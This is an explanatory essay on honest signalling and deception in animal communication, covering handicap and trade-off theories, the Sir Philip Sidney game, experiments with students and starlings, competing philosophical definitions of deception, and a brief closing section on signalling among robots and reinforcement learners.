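Common interest can explain why some signals are honest. A lost joey wants its mother to find it, so, as Ben Fraser points out, it would gain nothing from throwing its voice. But animals can also be honest when their interests conflict. An unhealthy gazelle would benefit from seeming fit, and a weak fighter from seeming strong. If their signals are honest, something must make exaggeration impossible or not worthwhile.

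### Who pays, and when

Biologists call a signal an index if senders can't fake it. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a spider that shakes its web to show a rival how heavy it is. Heavier spiders shake the web more, and every spider does best by shaking as hard as it can, so the rival can judge the spider's weight from the shaking.

Few signals are strictly impossible to fake. A red deer stag with a longer neck has a deeper roar, and tends to be bigger and a better fighter. A stag could grow a longer neck without becoming any stronger, but the neck would probably harm him more than the bluff would help. Chisausky and colleagues therefore think that most supposed indices are honest because faking them would do the signaller more harm than good. The exceptions are signals that directly display the quality in question. A difficult dance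 can't misrepresent a male bird's agility, but it could mislead a female that uses it to judge how well he finds food. Similarly, a gazelle's high jumps are a true index of how well it jumps, but not of how well it runs, which is what a predator needs to know.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that honest signals are handicaps. For example, only a peacock in good condition can bear the burden of a large tail. Alan Grafen modelled this idea mathematically in 1990. In his model, a male's chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of his signal's strength. Increasing the strength from 1 to 2 lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.81 for a male of quality 0.9, but from 0.5 to 0.25 for a male of quality 0.5. Better males can therefore bear stronger signals, but signalling lowers every male's chance of survival. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals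 quality must be a handicap. The claim that honest signals must always burden the signaller is known as the handicap principle.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest senders may pay nothing. In their simplest example, a sender can claim any quality up to its own for free, but dies if it claims more. Every sender then claims exactly its own quality. Real penalties are rarely so abrupt, but smoother ones can work too. Suppose a sender of quality *q* claims to have quality *q*′. It gains *H* from the receiver's response and pays a cost *D*. For honesty to be its best choice, the two must rise equally fast at the point where the claim is true:

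∂*D*/∂*q*′ = ∂*H*/∂*q*′ at *q*′ = *q*

For a signal to stay honest, its cost must rise steeply enough at the honest level to deter exaggeration, but the cost at that level need not be high. If the cost stays close to zero for lower claims and then climbs sharply, honest senders bear almost no cost.

Other animals can impose penalties like this. Male house sparrows have black bibs that seem to indicate fighting ability. The bibs take little effort to grow, but rivals attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. In the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, better fighters have more broken spots on their faces, and weak wasps with the faces of strong ones suffer more aggression. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) gives a human example. A gang tattoo does little harm to a loyal member, but may get him killed if he tries to join another group.

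Lachmann and colleagues expect signals to reduce the sender's fitness very little where receivers can detect and punish cheats, as when a sparrow checks a rival's bib by starting a fight. They expect signals to reduce it more where interests conflict and receivers can't check, as when a peahen chooses a mate without being able to test his genes. A rival that misreads an honest sparrow's bib may attack the bird, so selection should favour badges that are easy to read. Attacking a cheat must also benefit the attacker, or selection wouldn't maintain the penalty.

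These cases all fit a more general rule. Let *B* be what a sender gains by giving a strong signal instead of a weak one, and let *C* be the extra cost. Signalling is honest if *B* is greater than *C* for senders that have the quality receivers are looking for, and less than *C* for senders that lack it. The two kinds of sender may differ in their benefits, their costs or both. A trade-off that varies with the sender's quality or need in this way is called condition-dependent. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea with a model in which the cost that honest senders actually incur can be high, zero or negative. If it is negative, giving the signal is rewarding in itself.

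Signalling may still have to harm senders to stay honest if the harm can't differ between them. For example, a begging chick's calls might attract predators, and this risk could be about the same for hungry and well-fed chicks. But hungry chicks gain more from food, so a risk of the right size would deter only the well-fed ones.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991 Maynard Smith introduced a simple model of signalling between individuals whose interests conflict, called the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water to a soldier in greater need. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version with a parent and a child.

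The child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can beg, which lowers its fitness by *c*, or stay silent. The parent then decides whether to give it some food. Before subtracting any loss from begging, a child that gets the food has a fitness of 1. Without the food, a needy child loses *a* and a healthy child loses a smaller amount, *b*. The parent has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the food and loses *d* if it gives it away. Because they are related, each also adds the other's fitness, multiplied by *k*, to its own. *Attention-Seeking Displays* points out that *k* can also represent another stake in each other's survival, such as belonging to the same group.

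The parent wants to feed a needy child but not a healthy one if

*ka* ≥ *d* ≥ *kb*

and only a needy child will find it worthwhile to beg if

*a* ≥ *c* + *kd* ≥ *b*

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *a* is 0.8, and *b* and *d* are both 0.2. The parent counts half of the child's gain, which is 0.4 if the child is needy and 0.1 if it is healthy. Since giving costs the parent 0.2, it wants to feed only needy children. The child makes a similar calculation:

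| Child | Gain from the food | Half of the parent's loss | Most it would pay to get the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Healthy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Healthy children will also beg if begging costs less than 0.1, and even needy children will stay silent if it costs more than 0.7. Between these values, there is an honest equilibrium in which children beg only when needy and parents feed only children that beg. Begging costs healthy and needy children the same, so honesty depends on needy children gaining more from being fed.

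Honest begging can also have no cost. If begging had no cost for needy children but a cost of 0.15 for healthy ones, only needy children would beg, so no child would bear a cost. A parent could create this difference by ignoring later calls from any child it had found begging when full. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) makes the general point that models predict a particular cost of begging only if they assume that the cost doesn't depend on the child's condition.

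Cost-free signals can work even if begging costs every child the same, provided that need comes in more than two degrees. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that honest signals can be cost-free in the Sidney game under very general conditions. To adapt the example, suppose that the child's loss without food is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A child that would lose less than 0.1 prefers its parent to keep the food, because it counts half of the parent's loss of 0.2 as its own. All other children want the food and beg for it. Beggars would lose 0.55 on average, so the parent benefits from feeding them. The parent wouldn't feed children that would lose less than 0.4 if it could identify them, but it can't distinguish them from needier beggars. This is partial pooling, as with the earlier chick with two calls.

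The parent and child may also do without signals. Maynard Smith overlooked an equilibrium in which the child never begs and the parent always gives. In the original example, this equilibrium exists if more than a third of children are needy, because giving then benefits the parent on average. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) re-examines it with reinforcement learners.

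Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues argued in 1997 that the cost needed for stable honesty would leave both sides worse off than if the signal had never evolved (Quanta Magazine, 2013). Whether this happens in the example depends on how common need is. The next table compares the least costly honest signal, which has a cost of 0.1, with the best the parent can do without signals. Each number is an average that includes half of the relative's fitness.

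| Share of children that are needy | Child with signals | Child without | Parent with signals | Parent without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five (without signals, the parent never gives) | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Four in five (without signals, the parent always gives) | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

When most offspring are needy, nearly all of them lose fitness by begging, and the parent benefits only by not feeding the few healthy ones.

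### Partial honesty

If begging costs less than 0.1 in the example, complete honesty is impossible, but begging can still carry some information. This happens in a hybrid equilibrium, where needy children always beg, healthy children sometimes beg, and parents sometimes feed beggars. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger studied such equilibria in 2013.

Suppose a child loses 0.05 by begging and one child in five is needy. Out of every ten children, the two needy ones beg and so do four of the eight healthy ones. One in three beggars is therefore needy, which makes giving and keeping the food equally good for the parent. Parents feed half of the beggars. A healthy child would gain 0.1 from being fed, so begging brings it 0.05 on average, the same amount it loses by begging. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. When a child begs, the parent can raise its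 estimate of the probability that the child is needy from 20% to 33%, and a child that doesn't beg is certain to be healthy.

Parents gain nothing by responding in this equilibrium. They do slightly worse than they would if nobody begged, because begging reduces their children's fitness. They keep responding because if fewer healthy children begged, feeding beggars would become worthwhile, so more parents would do it and more healthy children would beg again. This fits poorly with the cooperation requirement, which explains a receiver's response by its benefits, since parents benefit at most temporarily, when exaggeration becomes rarer.

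Kane and Zollman tested how easily completely honest signalling and hybrid equilibria evolve. They generated 1,000 random Sidney games in which complete honesty was stable and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of these games, very few starting points led to honest signalling. Hybrid equilibria evolved significantly more often in games that allowed them. They then let the child in the game choose between a signal that reduced its fitness enough to support complete honesty and one that reduced it less and could support only a hybrid equilibrium. In the vast majority of these games, populations were more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium.

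These simulations are good evidence that costly honest signalling is hard to reach in the Sidney game, but not that partial honesty is the usual outcome in nature. Begging cost every child the same, so the simulations left out condition-dependent costs, which can allow honest signalling at no cost to the honest signaller. They also left out mutation, which Huttegger and Zollman had found makes hybrid equilibria more important in a similar game. In a real population, a hybrid equilibrium could also look like honest signalling with some random mistakes.

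### Tests with people and starlings

An experiment can separate the cost of honest signalling from the extra cost of cheating. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) did this with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer assigned some students to be senders, of high or low quality, and others to be receivers. A sender chose one of two symbols, and the receiver, who saw only the symbol, decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they received it. Receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and students changed roles between rounds.

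The researchers varied two things. One was whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use the "strong" symbol, used it for free or earned 100 forints by using it. The other was how much more the strong symbol cost than the weak one:

- nothing extra for either kind of sender
- 1,500 forints extra for both, which was more than the prize
- 1,500 forints extra for low-quality senders but only 200 for high-quality ones

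A symbol can earn its sender money and still have an extra cost if another symbol would have earned more. In one version, high-quality senders earned 100 forints with the strong symbol but 300 with the weak one. If paying for a signal makes it honest, the first variation should have mattered most, whereas if trade-offs matter, only the last of the three price differences should have produced reliable signals.

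| Condition | Honest signals | Receivers followed the signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality senders earned 100 | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| Strong symbol was free for them | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| High-quality senders paid 100 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| No extra cost | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Same extra cost for both | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Higher extra cost for low-quality senders | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

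The amount high-quality senders paid did not significantly affect any of the three measures, but the price difference between the symbols affected all of them. Receivers did better than chance only when the extra cost depended on quality. Honesty was highest in the version of this condition where high-quality senders earned money from the strong symbol.

Even then, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong symbol by the last rounds, while more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weak one. Twenty rounds may have been too few to learn the best strategy, especially when it meant giving up a larger immediate payment. Some students also tried to signal honestly when it didn't pay, perhaps because they knew they would soon be receivers themselves.

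Redondo and Parejo-Pulido found in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (2026) that begging by young birds, long a standard example of costly honest signalling, reveals little about hunger. They filmed 24 wild broods of six-day-old spotless starlings in Spain and analysed 934 feedings. They scored each chick's posture from 0 (not begging) to 4 (a full upright stretch) and recorded the order in which chicks began to beg. They then used mutual information to calculate how much this behaviour reduced uncertainty about the time since a chick's last meal.

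Hungrier chicks stretched higher and begged sooner, so begging was honest on average. But posture reduced uncertainty about hunger by only about 2.5%, and posture and begging order together reduced it by 3.3% to 4.1%. Parents usually delivered food within about four seconds of arriving. They favoured chicks that begged first, but also heavier chicks and those in better positions in the nest.

The researchers filmed the wild chicks during the busiest feeding period, when each was fed about every 17 minutes, so most of them may not have been very hungry. To test longer gaps, the researchers took two chicks from each of 25 nests into a laboratory and played them a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The share of displays that included a full stretch rose from 19% at 30 minutes to 36% at 60 and 48% at 90. Chicks usually reached their highest posture at once and then sank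 back through the lower ones, so the time they spent in a middle posture didn't indicate moderate hunger. Begging helped to distinguish very hungry chicks from recently fed ones but gave little information about those in between.

The percentages depend on how finely researchers divide the measurements. When Redondo and Parejo-Pulido sorted the durations of postures into percentiles, the laboratory estimates ranged from 42% to almost 100%, although hunger explained at most 6.4% of the variation in these durations. With only about 300 displays, so many categories can make chance patterns look informative. The overlap between chicks' postures at different levels of hunger is stronger evidence that begging is imprecise.

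The study didn't measure how much begging reduces a chick's fitness, but it weakens one reason for expecting a large reduction. Models that require a large reduction were designed to explain how parents could learn exactly how hungry their chicks are. If begging separates only extreme cases, partial pooling with signals that barely reduce fitness may be enough to explain it. A hybrid equilibrium could also produce imprecise begging, or some of the display may serve mainly to attract a parent's attention.

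### The defence of costly signalling

Chisausky and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false, but they defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, that some signals stay honest because of costs that honest senders actually incur. Their group includes Bergstrom and Zollman, who helped develop the alternatives. They argue that honest signals work the same way whether or not they are costly, and that the shape of the cost function determines how much cost honest senders incur. If the cost rises smoothly, they will usually incur some. For example, male barn swallows have tail streamers longer than is best for flying.

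The Budapest experiment doesn't count against the handicap hypothesis. In one version, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for either symbol and low-quality senders paid nothing. The strong symbol cost neither group extra, so the hypothesis doesn't predict honesty. When the extra cost was higher for low-quality senders and high-quality senders paid for the strong symbol, the handicap hypothesis and trade-off theory make the same prediction. In that version, high-quality senders also paid at most a twelfth of the prize for the strong symbol, so the experiment provides little evidence about expensive honest signals.

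The two sides therefore agree on much of the theory but still disagree about how often honest signalling has a substantial cost for the animal. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which a peacock's train did not hinder its movement, while Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signals had a high cost and disappeared when the cost was low. But raising the cost of a signal can also raise the cost of cheating, so the blue jay result could fit either view.

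*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* argues that researchers need to make animals' signals unreliable and then measure what the animals lose. Studying how well a peacock moves with its own train can't show what a weaker male would lose by growing one just as long.

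## Deception inside a working signalling system

A signal that is honest on average can still sometimes be false, and some senders take advantage of this. Subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys, for example, sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator. The calls distract dominant monkeys and let the callers get more food, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) describe in *Deception*.

A false alarm differs from coercion because it exploits a response that honest signals maintain. Capuchins respond to alarm calls because enough of the calls come from monkeys that have seen a predator. By contrast, small fish bite at an anglerfish's lure because worms are good to eat, and a stag's push works whatever other stags do.

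This limits how common false alarms can be. In the earlier example, the bird lost 1 unit by fleeing and saved 5 if the predator was real, so more than one call in five had to be true for fleeing to be worthwhile. If it lost 4 units by fleeing, more than four in five would have to be true. So the more receivers lose by responding to a false alarm, the rarer false alarms must be.

Sensory exploitation has a similar limit, since small fish would do better not to bite if most worms were lures. But worms would lose nothing if fish stopped biting, whereas honest callers would lose the benefit of calling if receivers stopped responding. Selection can therefore favour honest senders that change their signals. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, describe a similar process in harmless animals that resemble dangerous ones. As the harmless animals become more common, the shared appearance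 deters fewer predators. The dangerous species may then evolve a new appearance, and selection favours harmless animals that evolve to match it.

These limits describe the state that selection tends to produce, which a population may not have reached yet. *Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) discusses deceptive signals in some natural communication systems that are not evolutionarily stable.

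### Skyrms's definition

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms proposed that a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a false state or lowers the probability of the true one. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. This definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, so it can apply to fireflies as well as people. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that Skyrms judges benefit and expense by comparing each side's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the true state.

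Skyrms illustrated the definition with a game that Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) also analyse in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. Fallis and Lewis add a story about an imaginary species with three equally common kinds of female. A male can't tell which kind he has met, but he chooses where they mate. In each cell, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| Male's choice | State 1: land female | State 2: amphibious female | State 3: aquatic female |
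|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1: dry land | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Act 2: water | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Act 3: beach | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

Suppose land and amphibious females both whistle, while aquatic females rattle. After a whistle, the male chooses the beach because it gives him 8, while dry land or water would give him 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. After a rattle, he chooses the water. Every female gets 10, the highest payoff in the game, so neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

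The whistle is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. When an amphibious female whistles, the probability that she is a land female rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is misinformation. If the male had known what she was, he would have chosen the water, giving her 2 and himself 10. Instead, she gets 10 and he gets 8. The same is true of a land female, except that he would have chosen dry land.

Whether males really lose depends on what we compare the whistle with, as their average payoffs show:

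| Situation | Females' average | Males' average |
|---|---|---|
| No signals, so males always choose the water | 4 | 6.7 |
| Land and amphibious females both whistle | 10 | 8.7 |
| Males always know the kind of female | 4.7 | 10 |

Males do worse than they would with full information, but better than they would with no signals at all.

### One channel with two users

Martínez thinks it is misleading to describe this game as a contest in which females manipulate males. He treats the sender and receiver as two ends of a communication channel that they manage together. He analyses it with rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information a channel must carry to keep errors below a chosen level. Compressed music files show the same trade-off, since a smaller file usually sounds worse.

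In a signalling game, distortion measures how bad an act is in a given state:

*d* = (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*) / (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *p* is the payoff from that act in that state, and *p*ₘₐₓ and *p*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The rate is the mutual information between states and acts. For example, a game might have three equally likely states, each requiring a different act, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With no information, the receiver is wrong two times in three, so the average distortion is 2/3. Choosing the right act every time requires 1.58 bits. For any distortion in between, the theory gives the lowest rate that can achieve it.

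When interests differ, the sender and receiver each have their own measure of distortion. In the mating game, the shared whistle produces an average distortion of 0 for females and 0.13 for males. In another equilibrium, which suits males best, land females whistle and the other two kinds rattle. Males then choose dry land after a whistle and water after a rattle, and the average distortion is 0.53 for females and 0 for males. In both equilibria, neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

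The rate is 0.92 bits in both equilibria, and males could never use more, because to choose the best place they need to know only whether they have met a land female. The shared whistle therefore leaves the amount of information that reaches males' choices unchanged, but it separates aquatic females from the rest, when males would rather separate out land females.

Martínez then describes a compromise exactly halfway between the two equilibria. Males take 70% of land females and 30% of amphibious females to the beach, and otherwise choose the place best for themselves. Females average 7.3 and males 9.3. One way to arrange this is for females to have a separate call for each place. When an amphibious female gives the beach call, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%, and the probability that she is a land female rises from 33% to 70%. She gets 10 instead of 2, and the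 male gets 8 instead of 10. The call is therefore deceptive under Skyrms's definition, even though the arrangement as a whole favours neither side.

Martínez also points out that receivers have power over senders, because they can refuse to act in certain ways. Males, for example, never choose the beach in the equilibrium that suits them best. He argues that either males are manipulating females in that equilibrium or nobody is manipulating anyone in either equilibrium.

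Martínez's argument shows that a signal can meet Skyrms's definition without being part of an unfair arrangement, but the signal may still be deceptive. Two equally good poker players, for example, may break even over a year while bluffing each other constantly. Martínez disputes only the idea that such signals must be manipulative, not Skyrms's definition. His compromise is not an equilibrium, so it is better as a standard of fairness than as a prediction of how animals will behave.

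A forum post, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, accepts much of this but distinguishes signals designed to describe the world from signals designed to control what others do. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks so that doctors don't run out. The advice may produce the best overall result, but someone who takes it as information about how to avoid disease will draw the wrong conclusion.

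### Content that can be false

Shea and colleagues deny that the whistle in the mating game is deceptive. In their view, deception requires a signal with false content, and the whistle's content, "land or amphibious", is true whenever a female whistles. She withholds information the male would like, but he never acts as though she were a type she isn't.

Identifying deception requires a way to work out what a signal means. Shea and colleagues propose that a signal has what they call functional content only if a selection process maintains an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. That content is the state or states in which the response makes both sender and receiver better off than they would be without signals, because those successes help explain why both keep behaving as they do.

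To calculate a signal's meaning, Shea and colleagues start from a baseline, which is each side's average payoff when the receiver chooses its best act without any signals. In the mating game, the baseline is 4 for females and 6.7 for males. When a land or amphibious female whistles, she gets 6 more than her baseline and the male gets 1.3 more than his. Shea and colleagues weight the smaller gain by how likely each state (here, the kind of female) is after the signal. The gains and probabilities are the same for land and amphibious females, so the whistle means "land or amphibious", with equal weight on each.

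They contrast this with a game in which males display to females. One male in four is high-quality. If the female refuses to mate, each gets a payoff of 1. If she mates, the male gets 2, and she gets 2 if he is high-quality and 0 if he is low-quality. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2.

This game has a hybrid equilibrium like the one for begging chicks. High-quality males always display, low-quality males display a third of the time, and females accept half of the males that display. Out of every twelve males, three high-quality and three low-quality males display. A female that mates with a displaying male therefore gets a payoff of 1 on average, the same as if she had refused. If false displays were any more common, females would do better to refuse every male.

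The male must be of high quality for mating after a display to leave both sides better off than they would be without signals, so the display means "high quality". A low-quality male's display is therefore false. He has deceived the female if she mates with him, but has only attempted to deceive her if she refuses.

This account separates deception from error by requiring that the sender benefit and the receiver lose. A monkey that mistakes a falling branch for an eagle gives a call with false content, but usually gains nothing when the others flee. But if it happened to find food that the others had dropped, its call would meet all the conditions for deception. Skyrms excludes such lucky mistakes with the word "systematically".

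Because functional content belongs to signals at equilibrium, the account doesn't cover misleading behaviour that involves no signal, or false signals in populations whose behaviour is still changing. Shea and colleagues also acknowledge that some costly signals are a problem for the account. In certain equilibria of the Sir Philip Sidney game, both sides do worse than they would without signals, so begging has no functional content even though only needy children beg.

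### Moving away from the truth

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they think he was wrong about what it takes for a signal to do either.

They compare the whistle to a game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find nothing, the probability of each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is the wrong one, but nobody has misled you, because you know more than you did before. The whistle likewise rules out an aquatic female, which raises the probabilities a male assigns to the remaining possibilities.

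Skyrms's test can also count two steps as misleading when together they bring someone closer to the truth. Suppose that the first of three states is the true one:

| Stage | State 1 (true) | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After one signal | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| After another signal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each signal raises the probability of a false state, so each carries misinformation by Skyrms's definition. But by the end, the true state has become more likely and both false states less likely.

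Fallis and Lewis therefore say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but the proposed measures agree about many cases. For example, a low-quality male's display reduces accuracy on all of them, because it lowers the probability of the truth from 3/4 to 1/2 and there is only one false alternative.

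Immanuel Kant held that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms offered a version of the mating game as a counterexample because, by his account, every signal in it is deceptive at equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis reply that each signal just rules out a false state, so the game contains no deception.

Fallis and Lewis also think that Skyrms's test for sender benefit counts some mistakes as deception. In one of their games, a misleading signal gives the sender a payoff of 4, more than the 0 it would get if the receiver knew the truth. But a different signal would give it 12, and selection would make the misleading one rarer. Fallis and Lewis count a misleading signal as deceptive only if the sender's benefit explains why the signal persists or spreads. This also excludes lucky mistakes. A monkey that gives a mistaken alarm call may get food that others drop, but that occasional benefit doesn't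 explain why monkeys give alarm calls.

Fallis and Lewis's first example of real deception is a variation on the mating game. Land females whistle seven times out of nine and rattle otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have a third call. A whistle lowers the probability that the caller is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9, so it is misleading when an amphibious female gives it. This is an equilibrium, but males choose the beach after either a whistle or a rattle, so an amphibious female gets a payoff of 10 whichever call she gives. Her benefit therefore doesn't explain why she gives the misleading call, which makes the example weaker than they suggest.

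Their better example has different payoffs and gives females only two calls. At first, land females whistle, while aquatic and amphibious females rattle. Males respond to a rattle with the act that suits aquatic females, which gives an amphibious female a payoff of only 2. Their response to a whistle gives her 5, so selection favours amphibious females that whistle. When two in seven amphibious females whistle, their whistles mislead males, and these misleading calls are spreading because of their effect on males. Skyrms's definition misses this case because an amphibious female would get 10 if the male knew what she was.

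The same example counts against Godfrey-Smith's 2011 proposal that deceptive uses of a signal are those that would undermine it if they became more common. The proposal fits the low-quality males' displays well, but in this game amphibious females can whistle more and more often without giving males a reason to change their response. Once all of them whistle, the call means "land or amphibious" and no longer misleads anyone. Deception can therefore end either because receivers stop responding or because the signal's meaning changes.

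Some predatory fireflies copy another species' mating flash. Once males of that species have adjusted their responses to how common the predators are, a flash indicates to a male that he has found either a mate or a predator, but it doesn't change the relative chances of the two. Fallis and Lewis's approach therefore led them to the awkward conclusion in 2019 that such a flash is sneaky but not deceptive. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

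Several philosophers have tried to explain how such a flash can be false. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest equilibrium where each state has its own signal. Artiga, Birch and Martínez, in *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, describe a proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett that a signal's content comes from situations where sender and receiver share an interest. If the flash gets its meaning in this way from males and females of the prey species, predators can use it falsely however many of them there are.

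### Deception without a signal

All these definitions begin with signals, but animals can also mislead each other without signalling. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when that rival was around. Artiga and Paternotte cite this case and camouflage, and argue that a definition of deception should cover both.

Under a definition proposed in a 2017 paper, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and actually causes it. Misinformation is therefore an effect of the deceptive thing, which can be a call, a limp or the shape of an insect's body. The function can come from natural selection or from a person's intention, so the definition also covers lies.

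Deception differs from error in that its function is to mislead. When a capuchin wrongly thinks it has seen a predator, its alarm call misinforms the others, but this is an error even if the caller happens to gain food, because misinforming others isn't why capuchins give alarm calls. A drawback of this distinction is that the first false alarm of its kind might not count as deception, however much it resembled later ones, if the caller didn't intend to mislead and selection hadn't yet favoured the behaviour.

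The definition also doesn't require that the deceiver benefit or that its target lose. People tell white lies to spare others' feelings, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Artiga, Birch and Martínez report a possible animal example from Birch. Adult pied babblers, an African bird species, use a call that means "food" to lead young birds away from predators. The young birds find no food, but they are safer. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that receivers lose, but they keep the one that the sender or its genes benefit.

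Critics including Birch pointed out a problem with leaving "misinformation" undefined. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. When a bird sees a monarch, the monarch's colours raise the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, so they carry misinformation in Skyrms's sense. But they also accurately warn the bird of the unpleasant taste, so it would be odd to call them deceptive.

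Artiga and Paternotte (2023) treat deception as a kind of mimicry. A trait mimics something else if it partly copies that thing and its function is to produce the same representation in a receiver by doing so. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to produce a false representation. For example, a stick insect's shape has the function of making a bird represent a twig where there is an insect. Two unpalatable butterfly species that look alike don't make the bird represent anything false, since they only stop it from telling them apart. Artiga and Paternotte therefore distinguish deceiving from hiding the truth, as Shea and colleagues do.

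Their notion of a copy is so broad that a liar copies what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has ever said that sentence. It is less clear how the definition handles a true statement meant to deceive. Artiga and Paternotte mention someone who warns a distrustful listener that a road is dangerous, hoping the listener will conclude that it's safe. Perhaps the warning copies what a liar would say, but then mimicry adds little to the idea of intending someone to believe something false.

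A bigger drawback is that receivers must be able to represent the world. The earlier game-theoretic accounts apply to anything that responds to signals, including bacteria. Artiga and Paternotte say that either bacteria have some minimal form of representation or what looks like deception among them isn't deception. Camouflage raises a similar difficulty. A bird that overlooks a moth on a tree trunk is wrong if it represents "no prey here", but if it represents nothing about prey, it has only failed to learn something. It may be impossible to tell which has happened.

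Krstić argues in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception* that the functional account is the best available. Definitions based on signals can't explain cases where the deceiver sends no signal. Krstić has also defended an account of deception as manipulation, which can explain these cases, but grants that manipulation still has no satisfactory definition.

Krstić's conclusion is convincing if the aim is a single definition for lies, false alarms and stick insects. But a definition that broad covers some coercion as well as false signals, and the difference between them still helps explain how long deception can last. A false alarm works only while enough alarms are true, whereas a stick insect's disguise depends on there being plenty of real sticks, whose number doesn't depend on animals signalling honestly.

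The next table applies each definition to four cases, using the 2023 version of Artiga and Paternotte's account. Fallis and Lewis's entry for the stick insect is based on their 2021 suggestion that twigs could count as a limiting case of senders.

| Case | Skyrms | Shea and colleagues | Fallis and Lewis | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amphibious female gives the same whistle as every land female | Deception | Withholding information | Not misleading | Hiding the truth |
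| A low-quality male displays and the female mates with him | Deception | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| A monkey gives an alarm call by mistake | Error | Error, unless the caller happens to gain and the others lose | Error | Error |
| A bird takes a stick insect for a twig | Not covered | Not covered | Deception, if twigs count as senders | Deception |

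## Signalling learned by robots and reinforcement learners

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Training has a history, as evolution does, so the two questions behind the table of signals, cues and coercion still apply. The first is whether training strengthened the sender's output because of its effect on the receiver. The second is whether training strengthened the receiver's response because responding to that output increased the receiver's reward. The answers depend on which agents are learning and what they are rewarded for.

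| Training arrangement | Likely class of the sender's output |
|---|---|
| The sender learns to trigger a response that a fixed receiver learned for something else | Coercion |
| The receiver learns to use the output of a sender that earns nothing by influencing it | Cue |
| Both learn, and each earns reward through the other's part | Signal |
| Neither earns anything through the exchange | Side effect |

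Suppose a programmer trains a robot to approach red balls and then freezes its network so that it can't learn any more. If a second robot then learns to attract it with a red lamp, this is coercion, because the first robot acquired its response through training on balls. If the two robots had instead learned to use the lamp together, and the programmer had frozen the first robot only afterwards, the lamp would still be a signal, because freezing the network doesn't change how the response came about.

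Giving agents the same reward removes any conflict between them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will signal. If ten robots share a score, training can strengthen one robot's useless flash of light because the team happened to do well when it flashed. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, explain that calculating each robot's true contribution takes exponentially longer as the group grows, because it means considering every subset of robots. They also warn that even a slight mismatch between a robot's own reward and the group's can make the group perform worse.

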